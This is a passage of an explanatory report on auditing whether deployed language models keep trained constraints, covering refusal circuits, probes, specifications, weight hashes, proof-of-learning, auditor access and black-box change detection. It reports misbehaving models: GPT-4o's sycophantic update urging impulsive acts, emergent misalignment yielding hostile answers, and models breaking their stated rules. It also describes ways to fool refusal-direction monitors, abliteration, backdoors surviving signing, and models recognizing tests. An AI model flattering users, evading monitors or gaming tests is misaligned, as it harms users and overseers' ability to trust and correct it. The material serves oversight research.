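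So all three models had a working refusal circuit before safety training but still answered many harmful requests. An auditor who found such a circuit would know that the model can refuse, but not how often it does.

Abu Shairah and colleagues found something similar in models that had lost their safety training. They computed a safety direction for models in the Dolphin series from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then edited the weights to strengthen it. This restored refusals without retraining, so the models must have retained something usable even though they no longer refused reliably. Messenger's scanner had rated two models from the same series as critical. The method used to look for the marker can therefore affect whether it is judged present.

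For a company, this second inference is more dangerous, because if it is wrong, the company installs an unsafe model. DarkIdol and the abliterated Gemma model were already available for download when Messenger tested them, and there is no sign that their creators were trying to fool a scanner.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Tools that read a model's internals had mixed results in AuditBench, but in the study of 61 small models they generally did better with the original model for comparison.

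Yu and colleagues tracked the refusal circuit in Llama 3 8B across 20 checkpoints saved at successive stages of its safety training. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the fraction of neurons in either circuit that were in both. When the search for each checkpoint's circuit started from the previous checkpoint's circuit, the overlap between neighboring checkpoints fell gradually from 0.98 to 0.78. The overlap between the base model's circuit and later ones was about 0.60.

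These figures aren't a reliable measure of how much the model had changed, because independent searches of the same checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 0.26 on average. A company that ran a new search on each version could get a value that low even if the weights were identical. The circuits also changed while training was making the model refuse more, so a changed circuit isn't a sign of a weaker constraint.

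Yu and colleagues conclude that models contain several refusal circuits, each able to produce refusals on its own. If so, it is odd that removing one circuit from a base model stopped almost all of its refusals. The circuits may all depend on a few shared neurons, or removing one may damage the others.

The circuits seem to matter for safety training. When the researchers trained only the circuit in Llama 3 8B, the model afterwards gave harmful answers to 5.5% of requests, compared with 20.3% when they trained the same number of random neurons. This makes it more plausible that changing the circuit could affect safety, but the researchers didn't test whether the overlap predicts how often a model refuses.

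Small internal changes can also have large effects on behavior. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning left the relevant mechanisms largely intact. In one, Lee and colleagues trained a model to be less toxic and could undo the training by rescaling a few weights. A company that approved an update because few weights had changed could miss an edit like that.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a property, such as whether the current request is harmful. Messenger's scanner gives one score for a whole model, while a probe gives a separate reading for each prompt, so a company could also run a probe while an agent is working. The simplest probe measures the activations' projection onto a refusal direction and flags any value above a cutoff.

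Such a reading can fail under attack. Arditi and colleagues added a string of text, found by an optimization program, to harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B would normally refuse. With this text, the model's activations along the refusal direction closely resembled those for harmless requests. Random text of the same length had no such effect. A monitor that relied on the refusal direction would probably have missed these requests, even though the weights were unchanged. The experiment used one model and one attack string, so other cases may differ.

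A probe for harmfulness might do better. Arditi and colleagues mention earlier work by Zou and colleagues in which similar attacks hardly changed the model's representation of harm. But such a probe only detects that a request is harmful, so the company still wouldn't know whether the model was about to refuse it.

Joad and colleagues tried to get closer to refusal itself. They used sparse autoencoders and calculated a score for each feature that these picked out:

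Δ = (share of refused harmful prompts on which it is active) − (share of answered harmless prompts on which it is active)

Some high-scoring features appeared in many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to a topic or style. Strengthening the top ten made the model refuse more, much as adding a refusal direction did. But the prompts in the first group are both harmful and refused, so a feature that only detects harm would also score well. Comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered would better separate refusal features from harm features.

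Anyone who knows which marker a company checks can also train a model to keep that marker while changing its behavior.

### Markers for an operator's own rule

Almost all of this research is about requests for things like weapons, malware and fraud. Emailing a contract to an outside lawyer is harmless by that standard, so a direction computed from harmful prompts may play little part when an agent refuses to do it. The closest evidence, from refusals unrelated to safety, is mixed. Some of those refusals survived the removal of the safety direction, which suggests that a company rule against sending the email might survive abliteration too. But adding any of the 11 directions affected refusals in general, which suggests that different kinds of refusal partly share a mechanism, and damage to the shared part could weaken the email rule as well. None of the 11 categories was a rule set by an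 operator.

Scanning the model can't show whether version A of the email agent has the rule, because the rule is a line in the rules file and the weights are the same with or without it.

For version B, the company could write its own pairs of prompts, identical except that one has an address inside the company's domain and the other an address outside it. Any model that can read an address will probably represent this difference, whether or not it refuses, so the company would also need to run the same measurement on the version from before the email fine-tuning. If the separation between the two kinds of prompt is about the same in both versions, the marker reflects only the address. If the separation is larger in the fine-tuned version, the company would still need to weaken the rule in several copies and check that the separation shrinks as the copies send more mail outside the domain.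 None of the studies discussed here tried this with an operator's rule.

A scan is more useful for checking whether a downloaded model matches its label. The similarity to a reference was 0.55 for the abliterated Llama model and 0.38 for Dolphin 2.9, both far below Messenger's limit of 0.8. A company could catch substitutions like these before installing the model, but only if it can read the activations. Vendors that sell access to a model over the internet usually don't allow that.

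## Specifications, training records and auditors' access

Nobody can read a trained disposition in the weights, but people often write about it. For version B of the email agent, a company might have a specification of how the developers want the model to behave and a training record of what they did to it, including the data and settings they used. It might also have the model's own answer when someone asks what its rules are.

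| Question | Specification | Training record | Model's own statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule there? | Shows that the developer wants it | Shows what the developer did to instill it | Shows that the model can state it |
| Is it unchanged? | Shows changes in what the developer wants | Shows any later training, and identifies the weights | Hints at a change if the answer changes |
| Does it reach the model when it acts? | No evidence | Good evidence, if the weights in use match the record | No evidence |
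| Does the model act on it? | No evidence | Weak evidence | A claim to test |

### Published specifications

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published specifications for their models, the Model Spec and Claude's constitution, according to Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organization GovAI. Unlike a rules file, a specification may not be in the model's context when it answers. The developer uses it during training, which changes the model's weights. For example, Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce artificial training data and rank responses. A diff between two versions of a specification therefore shows a change in what the developer wants, but the model itself may not have changed.

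Neither company claims that its models fully comply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of current models' behavior. It gives four reasons why models depart from the Spec: training may lag behind the text, training may accidentally teach something contrary to it, training can't cover every situation, and a model may produce the right outputs in training for reasons that lead to the wrong ones elsewhere. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) also warn that Claude may not always live up to the document. They add that some of Anthropic's specialized models don't fully fit it, so a reader has to know which model is in use.

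The constitution is harder to test than a list of rules because it sets a few hard constraints but otherwise favors judgment. Askell and colleagues concede that clear rules make violations easier to identify. Somebody has to judge each case, as with the ban on embarrassing customers.

A specification also leaves out anything its developer would rather hide. Chan gives the example of a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve some person or organization. A model could follow every line of its published specification and still have one. Chan worries that pressure to report high compliance could lead companies to write vaguer specifications or drop the difficult parts.

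### Comparing specifications with behavior

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models against specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts and kept 20 for each of 118 statements. In the main comparison, a company's own model answered the prompts and then judged whether the answers complied. The researchers reason that a model should at least satisfy its developer's specification when the developer's own model is the judge. Anthropic's model complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64.0%.

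The researchers chose prompts that would draw both good and bad answers, so these figures aren't failure rates in ordinary use. Google's figure is also doubtful because its specification was a set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, and Chan says it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

The judges could also be too literal. OpenAI's text told models to help prevent imminent harm, but to do so with disclaimers and generic advice. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them as noncompliant, although CPR is how one would prevent the harm. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule. A company that saw only the low score might have tried to fix the models instead of the rule.

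OpenAI published its own test in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one, the developer tells the model to answer with a single haiku no matter what, and the user asks for three. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

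Chance alone could explain the two-point drop. GPT-5 Thinking also graded itself, which may have raised its score. With two or three prompts per clause, the test can show broad trends but can't establish that a model reliably follows any one clause. Guo and Wolfe call it a low-resolution view and note that the prompts are everyday requests, without tricks or tool use.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* used an auditing agent to hold long, adversarial conversations with seven models per specification, testing 205 rules from Anthropic's document and 197 from OpenAI's. The violation rate for Anthropic's rules fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and the rate for OpenAI's fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers could not tell whether the improvement came from training on the specification, from better training in general, or from newer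 models recognizing the test.

Rhodes and Singer (2026) report the worst results, in *BMMS*. Their system extracts the rules from any policy document and writes four prompts for each: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an adversarial one. On the Model Spec's "must" and "must not" rules, GPT-4o failed 36.2% of the prompts. It failed at least one of the four prompts for 70.7% of these rules.

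So three studies measured GPT-4o against OpenAI's Model Spec and reported four quite different failure rates.

| Study | What it counted | GPT-4o's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* | Confirmed violations in adversarial conversations | 11.7% |
| Guo and Wolfe | Everyday answers scoring below 6 out of 7 | 28% |
| Rhodes and Singer | Prompts failed, strict rules only | 36.2% |
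| Rhodes and Singer | Strict rules broken at least once | 70.7% |

The adversarial conversations produced the lowest rate, probably because those researchers counted a violation only after rechecking the flagged conversation against the specification. The choice of judge also affects the rate. When Rhodes and Singer had three models score stored answers, GPT-4o's failure rate on the strict rules was 22.5%, 35.0% and 42.5%. The judges ranked the tested models in almost the same order, so the method is better for comparing two models than for deciding whether one is good enough.

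GPT-4o's failures are also weak evidence about whether OpenAI's training works, because the version tested was sixteen months older than the version of the Model Spec used. GPT-5.5 came out four months after that version of the Spec. On half of the prompts, the failure rate on strict rules was 31.7% for GPT-5.5, 41.5% for GPT-4o, and 22.0% and 23.2% for two Claude models. The Claude models did better even though OpenAI wrote the Spec for its own models, so a published specification is evidently a poor guide to which model will follow it best.

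An email company could feed its own rules into a system like this, but it would have to check the extracted rules. Rhodes and Singer found that extraction tended to drop qualifications. "Never email outsiders unless the account manager approves" might become "never email outsiders". Every approved message would then count as a violation.

Developers don't test everything they specify. Chan points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex covers destructive actions but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should. Chan recommends that developers report a result for every behavior in the specification, or explain why there isn't one.

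### Asking a model for its own rules

Asking the model what rules it follows would take less work. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models five questions about each of 45 kinds of harmful request, including whether they would ever comply and whether the phrasing mattered. A judging model sorted the answers into absolute rules ("I always refuse"), conditional rules, rules that also depend on framing, and answers too vague to use. Mittal then tested the models on benchmark prompts in fresh conversations, producing 47,496 observations, and calculated how often they behaved as their stated rules predicted.

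| Model | Absolute rules claimed | Unusable answers | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 13 of 45 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 0 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 0 | 0.294 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 45 | 0 | 0.245 |

DeepSeek's stated rule was to always refuse requests for religious proselytizing, but it then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. It broke the rule on all ten prompts in the category. The post seems harmless, so the fault was arguably in the stated rule rather than the behavior. Mittal acknowledges that demanding precise criteria in the questions may have made the models' stated rules firmer than they would otherwise have been.

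A larger problem is that the consistency score mostly measures how often a model refuses. Mittal's method predicted that a model would refuse every prompt in the harmful set, whichever type of rule it stated, and all 14,072 recorded violations came from that set. A model that refused everything would therefore score almost perfectly, whatever it had claimed. Mittal also counted a prompt as refused when the content filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocked it before the model could answer, which may have raised o4-mini's score. The judging model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was one of the four models under test, although Mittal describes it as external to them.

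The study still gives a good reason not to treat a model's statement as a record of its training. The statement is another output of the same weights, to a different prompt. As with the AuditBench models, training can change what the agent says about emailing outsiders without changing what it does. The company should investigate if the agent says it is allowed to email outsiders, but it learns very little if the agent says it isn't.

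### What a weight hash proves

A training record is useful only if it belongs to the model in use. The developer can link the two by signing a hash of the model's weights. A company that downloads the model can then check that the file has not changed since the developer signed the hash.

A signed model file can still be unsafe. A developer can sign a model that contains a backdoor, and someone who abliterates a model can sign the result with their own key. Checking the signature also depends on knowing whose key to trust.

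Legitimate conversions can break the hash match. Operators often quantize a model, storing each weight with less precision to save memory. Rounding 0.1234 to 0.12 may barely change the model's behavior, but it completely changes the hash, so a strict hash check would raise a false alarm about every quantized copy.

The company can deal with this by recording the hash of the original file, the conversion program and its settings, and the hash of the quantized file. Anyone with the original can then repeat the conversion and should get an identical file, as long as the program always gives the same output for the same input. A match proves where the quantized file came from, but the email refusal may not have survived the loss of precision, so the company also has to run its tests on the quantized version.

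A company that buys access to a model over the internet can't hash the weights file. Chan suggests that developers could use hardware-signed attestation, in which the machine that runs the model signs a statement about what it is running. Chan's example is a system prompt, which outsiders could compare with the published one. In principle, the signed statement could also include the hash of the weights, which would show that requests reach the fine-tuned model. Chan notes that attestation may make the system slower.

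### Proving which data produced the weights

A data manifest lists the files used in training, ideally with a hash and a source for each. A training log adds the settings, the order of the data and regular checkpoints. An auditor might learn from these that version B's fine-tuning included 2,000 refusals to email outsiders and no examples of the agent sending such mail. But the developer wrote these records, and an auditor can't tell from a manifest whether someone left a file out.

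Jia and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2021 called proof-of-learning. Training consists of many small calculations that someone else can repeat. In the simplest case, one step is

W_{t+1} = W_t − η ∇L(W_t, B_t)

W_t is the weights after *t* steps, B_t is the next batch of data, and L measures the model's error on that batch. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets how far the weights move the other way. A verifier loads a saved checkpoint, runs the recorded batches through these steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint:

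‖W_replayed − W_recorded‖ ≤ δ

The two won't match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently and the differences accumulate. The tolerance δ allows for this, but it also makes cheating possible, and other researchers later forged records that passed the check. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added a test based on memorization. A model does unusually well on data it has just seen, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the batches the log lists immediately before it. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh addressed the rounding differences and reproduced training exactly on different types of chip, for models of up to 117 million parameters.

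The computing and storage that replay requires are a serious obstacle for large models. Replaying a whole run takes about as much computing as the original. A verifier can replay a sample, but if the developer falsified one of 1,000 segments, replaying ten at random will find it only 1% of the time. One checkpoint of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes 140 gigabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints take 140 terabytes. Most training methods also need additional saved numbers to resume from a checkpoint.

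Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that it followed the recorded steps without revealing the data or the weights. They are even further from practical use. Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters, and training them takes many steps.

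Version B is much easier to verify than a frontier model. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples might take only hours, so an outside party could repeat the whole fine-tuning run. But even a perfect replay would begin from the same starting model, so it would reproduce any backdoor that model already had.

### Why the data don't settle the disposition

Even with a complete manifest and a proof that it is accurate, the company can't work out from the data what the model learned, as two experiments from 2025 showed.

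In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and the original model never did. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

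A reviewer who inspected the data would have found the security holes and might have rejected the data, but would have had little reason to predict the hostile answers, since the examples contained only code. Betley and colleagues also trained a control model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model didn't become hostile. A scanner that looked only for security holes would have rated the two data sets equally bad.

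Inspection reveals even less in *Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues. They instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing everything except the numbers, they fine-tuned another copy on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for their favorite animal, the original model named the owl 12% of the time and the fine-tuned copy more than 60% of the time.

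The researchers repeated this with a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, while models trained on numbers from ordinary models almost never did. Language models that examined the number lists couldn't reliably detect the traits.

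The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem showing that if two models start out identical, a small enough step of training on one model's outputs moves the other toward it, whatever the outputs are about. An auditor should therefore ask which model wrote the training data, as well as what the data contain. In this experiment, an auditor could have spotted the problem from a manifest recording the source of each file, even though the content looked harmless.

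Both experiments used deliberately unusual data, so they don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning has such effects. Askell and colleagues believe that training Claude on even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects. They suggest that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the user's interest, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the user. Similarly, thousands of examples of refusing outside mail might make the email agent reluctant to help with anything unusual. The company couldn't tell from reading those examples whether this had happened.

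### Levels of access

How much of this evidence an auditor can collect depends on what the developer provides. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access, which apply to the email agent roughly as follows.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Use for the email rule |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Count how often the agent emails outsiders |
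| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Estimate rare failures from fewer tests |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to fine-tune | Compare versions internally and look for a hidden exception |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Learn what the training was for and which tests the agent failed |

The last row doesn't include the others, so an auditor who has every document but can't send the model a message can't run any tests.

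Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are insufficient. There are too many possible inputs to try, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't tell which part of a system produced them. In Mittal's o4-mini results, for example, a refusal could come from the model or from Azure's filter. If the company later moved the model to a service without that filter, some of those refusals might disappear.

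With access to the weights, auditors can also use methods such as limited fine-tuning, which Kane and colleagues used to expose planted behavior that ordinary attacks had missed. Documents can be just as useful. A log showing that the developer trained the agent on the auditor's own test prompts would make a perfect score weaker evidence that the constraint is present. An evaluator working inside the company could also ask the engineers why they trained on those prompts.

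There is also a good case for queries. In both Messenger's study of altered models and AuditBench, the best overall results came from checks that used only the models' outputs. These results partly support a claim Google made while lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, and Google had an obvious interest in keeping its code private.

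An auditor needs at least to query the agent, because the company wants to know what the agent does. Weights and documents help the auditor decide what to ask and how much to trust the answers. They matter most when the developer might have hidden something or trained the model to pass the tests.

Developers worry that auditors who are given a model's weights could leak them. Casper and colleagues describe a way to avoid this: the auditor can run any procedure on the model through the developer's systems but can't copy the weights. Auditors can also work in secure rooms, under contracts like those used in other industries.

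### What auditors can demand in late 2026

For years, developers decided what access outside auditors got. Casper and colleagues reported in January 2024 that, as far as was publicly known, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had involved only queries and limited documentation.

Illinois has since become the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the audit duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The duty does not begin until January 1, 2028. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company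 at the $500 million threshold, and $3 million for later violations.

The act also sets rules for access, reporting and publishing results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says in its summary that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and that the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days.

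These audits will check whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, which covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran every test it had promised without learning how reliably the model follows any particular rule. Chan says the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to submit their specifications to regulators, but the duty to document compliance probably covers only behavior linked to systemic risks, such as manipulating people. Neither the audits nor that duty covers a ban on outside mail, so the email company can get only the access its contract with the vendor provides.

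Whatever access auditors have, someone needs to combine the evidence. One format is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the email agent, the main claim might be that it emails an outsider less than once in 200 requests. A signed hash would identify the model, and 600 realistic tests without a failure would support the rate. A critic could then challenge a specific step, for example by showing that real customers write requests quite different from those in the tests.

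A safety case for a training run is harder to make, because the developer has to argue that the run is safe before the final weights exist. The developer can describe the data and the plan, but the experiments with insecure code and number lists show that these may reveal little about the resulting model. To make a convincing case, the developer would also have to specify which tests it will run at each checkpoint and what results would make it stop the run.

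## Detecting change in deployed models

Suppose the email company rents its model instead of running its own copy. The agent sends each request to the vendor's API and names the model with an identifier such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14". The company can't hash the weights or see a diff of the vendor's software, and the identifier may stay the same when either changes.

Deployed models do change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved quite differently in June 2023 than in March, and *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) notes that the differences extended to safety behavior. Some changes are accidental. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recount in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone noticed. At their peak, the bugs affected 16%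 of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

The company may want to know whether the model has changed at all, or whether the agent has become more likely to email outsiders. It can check for any change with little testing, using prompts unrelated to email. To find out whether the refusals have weakened, it has to send requests that the agent should refuse, usually many of them.

### Comparing outputs from two dates

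To check for any change, the company sends the same prompts on two dates and compares the answers. Even an unchanged model's answers will differ somewhat, so a two-sample test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If that would happen less than, say, 5% of the time, the test flags a change.

One way to measure the difference is the total variation distance:

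TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Here p(x) is the share of answers that were x on the first date, and q(x) is the share on the second. If a model answers "Yes" 50% of the time and "No" 50% of the time in March, then "Yes" 80% and "No" 20% in June, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if no answer appears on both dates.

The company could also rerun a large benchmark every day, but that gets expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project that tried this with five APIs and stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

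### Border inputs

Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper test called B3IT. It checks only the first token of each answer and uses "border inputs", which are prompts where two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely.

A model gives every possible next token a score, z. The temperature, T, determines how strongly the scores affect the choice:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

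Suppose two tokens both score 10 and all others score far lower, so each of the two has a 50% chance at any temperature. The vendor then changes the weights slightly, and the first token's score rises to 10.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises only to 50.25%, and the company would need nearly 500,000 samples from each date to detect that reliably, by the earlier sample-size formula. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability rises to 99.995%, so a prompt that used to get two different answers now almost always gets the same one.

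The same small change would have no visible effect on a prompt whose top two tokens score 10 and 7, because at a low temperature the model would give the first token practically every time, both before and after the change. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio goes to zero if one token is ahead and, for almost any small change in the weights, to infinity if the top tokens are tied.

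Exact ties between scores are common enough to find by trial and error, although in theory they should almost never occur because the scores can take any value. The researchers attribute the ties to computers rounding the scores and to small variations between runs on the same server.

B3IT works as follows:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that get more than one first token.
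2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each and record the answers as a reference.
3. At each later check, send each of the five prompts three times.
4. Calculate the distance from the reference for each prompt, and raise an alarm if the average is too high.

Using several prompts reduces false alarms. If the model is evenly split between two tokens, it will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in 1,000.

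Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open models with up to 9 billion parameters, which they altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise. The AUROC was 0.9, so an altered model had a higher distance than an unaltered one about 90% of the time. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour for a year would cost $2.20. The best competing method that also used only outputs reached 0.61 at that price, and 0.88 for $67. B3IT still reached 0.87 when the alteration was a single fine-tuning step on one example.

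The researchers then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, each one provider's service for one model, and found them on up to 78%. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of these, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Another changelog entry may explain two more. The other five have no confirmed cause, and nobody knows how many changes the method missed.

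It is unclear whether B3IT would work as well on the most capable models. The survey of 131 endpoints left out any that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. The method failed on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. Some models don't let customers set the temperature. Facchini (2026) notes in *Auditing a Moving Target* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is one of them.

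### Tests on features and ranks

Other tests use longer answers. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had each of five OpenAI models write 2,000 fictional reviews, along with news stories and tweets. They scored the texts on features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, then compared the scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) is the share of texts in the first set that score x or lower, and F₂(x) is the same for the second set. If 30% of the old reviews and 55% of the new ones score zero or lower for sentiment, D is at least 0.25.

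Testing many features increases the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent features and a 5% false alarm rate for each, at least one would raise a false alarm 64% of the time. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of features, which lowers the false alarm rate for each to 0.25%.

The models that Dima and colleagues told apart were entirely different, so a single round of fine-tuning would probably be harder to detect. Their method could be useful when a change makes a small difference to many answers. For example, a hidden instruction to be slightly more positive about a product might not make any single reply look odd, but it would shift the average sentiment.

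If the vendor claims to serve an open-weight model, the company can run a trusted copy for comparison. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent each of 100 prompts from real conversations once to the vendor and 100 times to the trusted copy. They scored each answer by finding every token's position in the copy's list of likely next tokens and averaging the logarithms of those positions. For each prompt, they then ranked the vendor's answer by score among the copy's 100.

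If the models are the same, about a tenth of the vendor's answers should fall into each tenth of the ranking. If too many fall at one end, the vendor's model tends to use words that the trusted copy would use less often or more often, depending on the end. Because the prompts look like normal traffic, a dishonest vendor can't easily recognize the test and send it to the right model.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that the vendor diverted to an altered model from 0% to 100%, and averaged how often the test raised an alarm. The average was between 86% and 90% for system prompts meant to break a model's safety training. For versions of Gemma and Mistral with weights rounded to 8 bits, it was about 5%, which is the false alarm rate the test is designed to have.

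### What an alarm means

An alarm could mean that the vendor has fine-tuned the model, quantized it, added a system prompt, replaced it, or moved the same model to different chips. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500 examples, either harmless or harmful, and their test detected the change early in training in both cases. So the company can't tell from an alarm alone whether its agent has become more likely to email outsiders.

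One of the tests in that study raised a false alarm about Mistral 7B on Hugging Face because of a missing space, which wouldn't make an agent any more likely to email outsiders. The test, from earlier research by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares answers character by character. Hugging Face's service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. The test reported a difference in every trial before Zhu and colleagues put the space back, and in 21% of trials afterward.

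A bug like Anthropic's could cause a false pass. Suppose 16% of requests go to faulty servers, where the agent refuses only 40% of requests to email outsiders instead of 99%. Its overall refusal rate drops to about 90%. Suppose also that the model on those servers always gives the same first token for a border input that used to produce two tokens equally often. Across all servers, that token now comes up 58% of the time (0.84 × 0.5 + 0.16), so the distance from the reference is only 0.08. With three samples per prompt, B3IT would almost certainly miss this change. About 80 email requests before the change and 80 after it would probably reveal the drop in refusals, as in the earlier example of a fall from 99% to 90%.

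B3IT would also miss a change if the vendor sent only long agent sessions to a cheaper model, because B3IT's prompts are very short. The company should therefore rerun its email tests after every alarm, and periodically even without one. It should report the results separately from any overall score. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) compared several versions of language models and found that tests aimed at a specific risk can reveal declines that overall scores miss.

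### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Knowing that a model has changed isn't enough, as OpenAI found when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new, sycophantic version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

For this update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to relying too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, so outsiders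 can't verify it.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. The small number of users who were given the new version also seemed to like it when OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, although they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable results and launched the update.

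By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing the new reward had encouraged. If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on those ratings produces more flattery, and a trial that counts the same ratings will make the result look like an improvement. The email agent could go wrong the same way if its developers trained and tested it on customer ratings, since customers may well prefer an agent that writes to them directly.

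OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so reading it would not have revealed that the model was sycophantic. Testing each change separately didn't reveal this either. OpenAI would have needed to test the combined model for sycophancy and compare the result with the previous version's.

OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behavior block a launch, even when those concerns rest on testers' impressions and the metrics look good. That might have stopped this update. But nobody has published how often testers have concerns about harmless updates, so the policy could cause many false alarms.

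### When an audit result expires

People often rely on an audit long after it was run. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year. Facchini examined whether results stay accurate that long, measuring bias rather than refusals. Facchini varied the founder's name and university in a startup pitch and asked models from five companies to decide how much to invest. The audit ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

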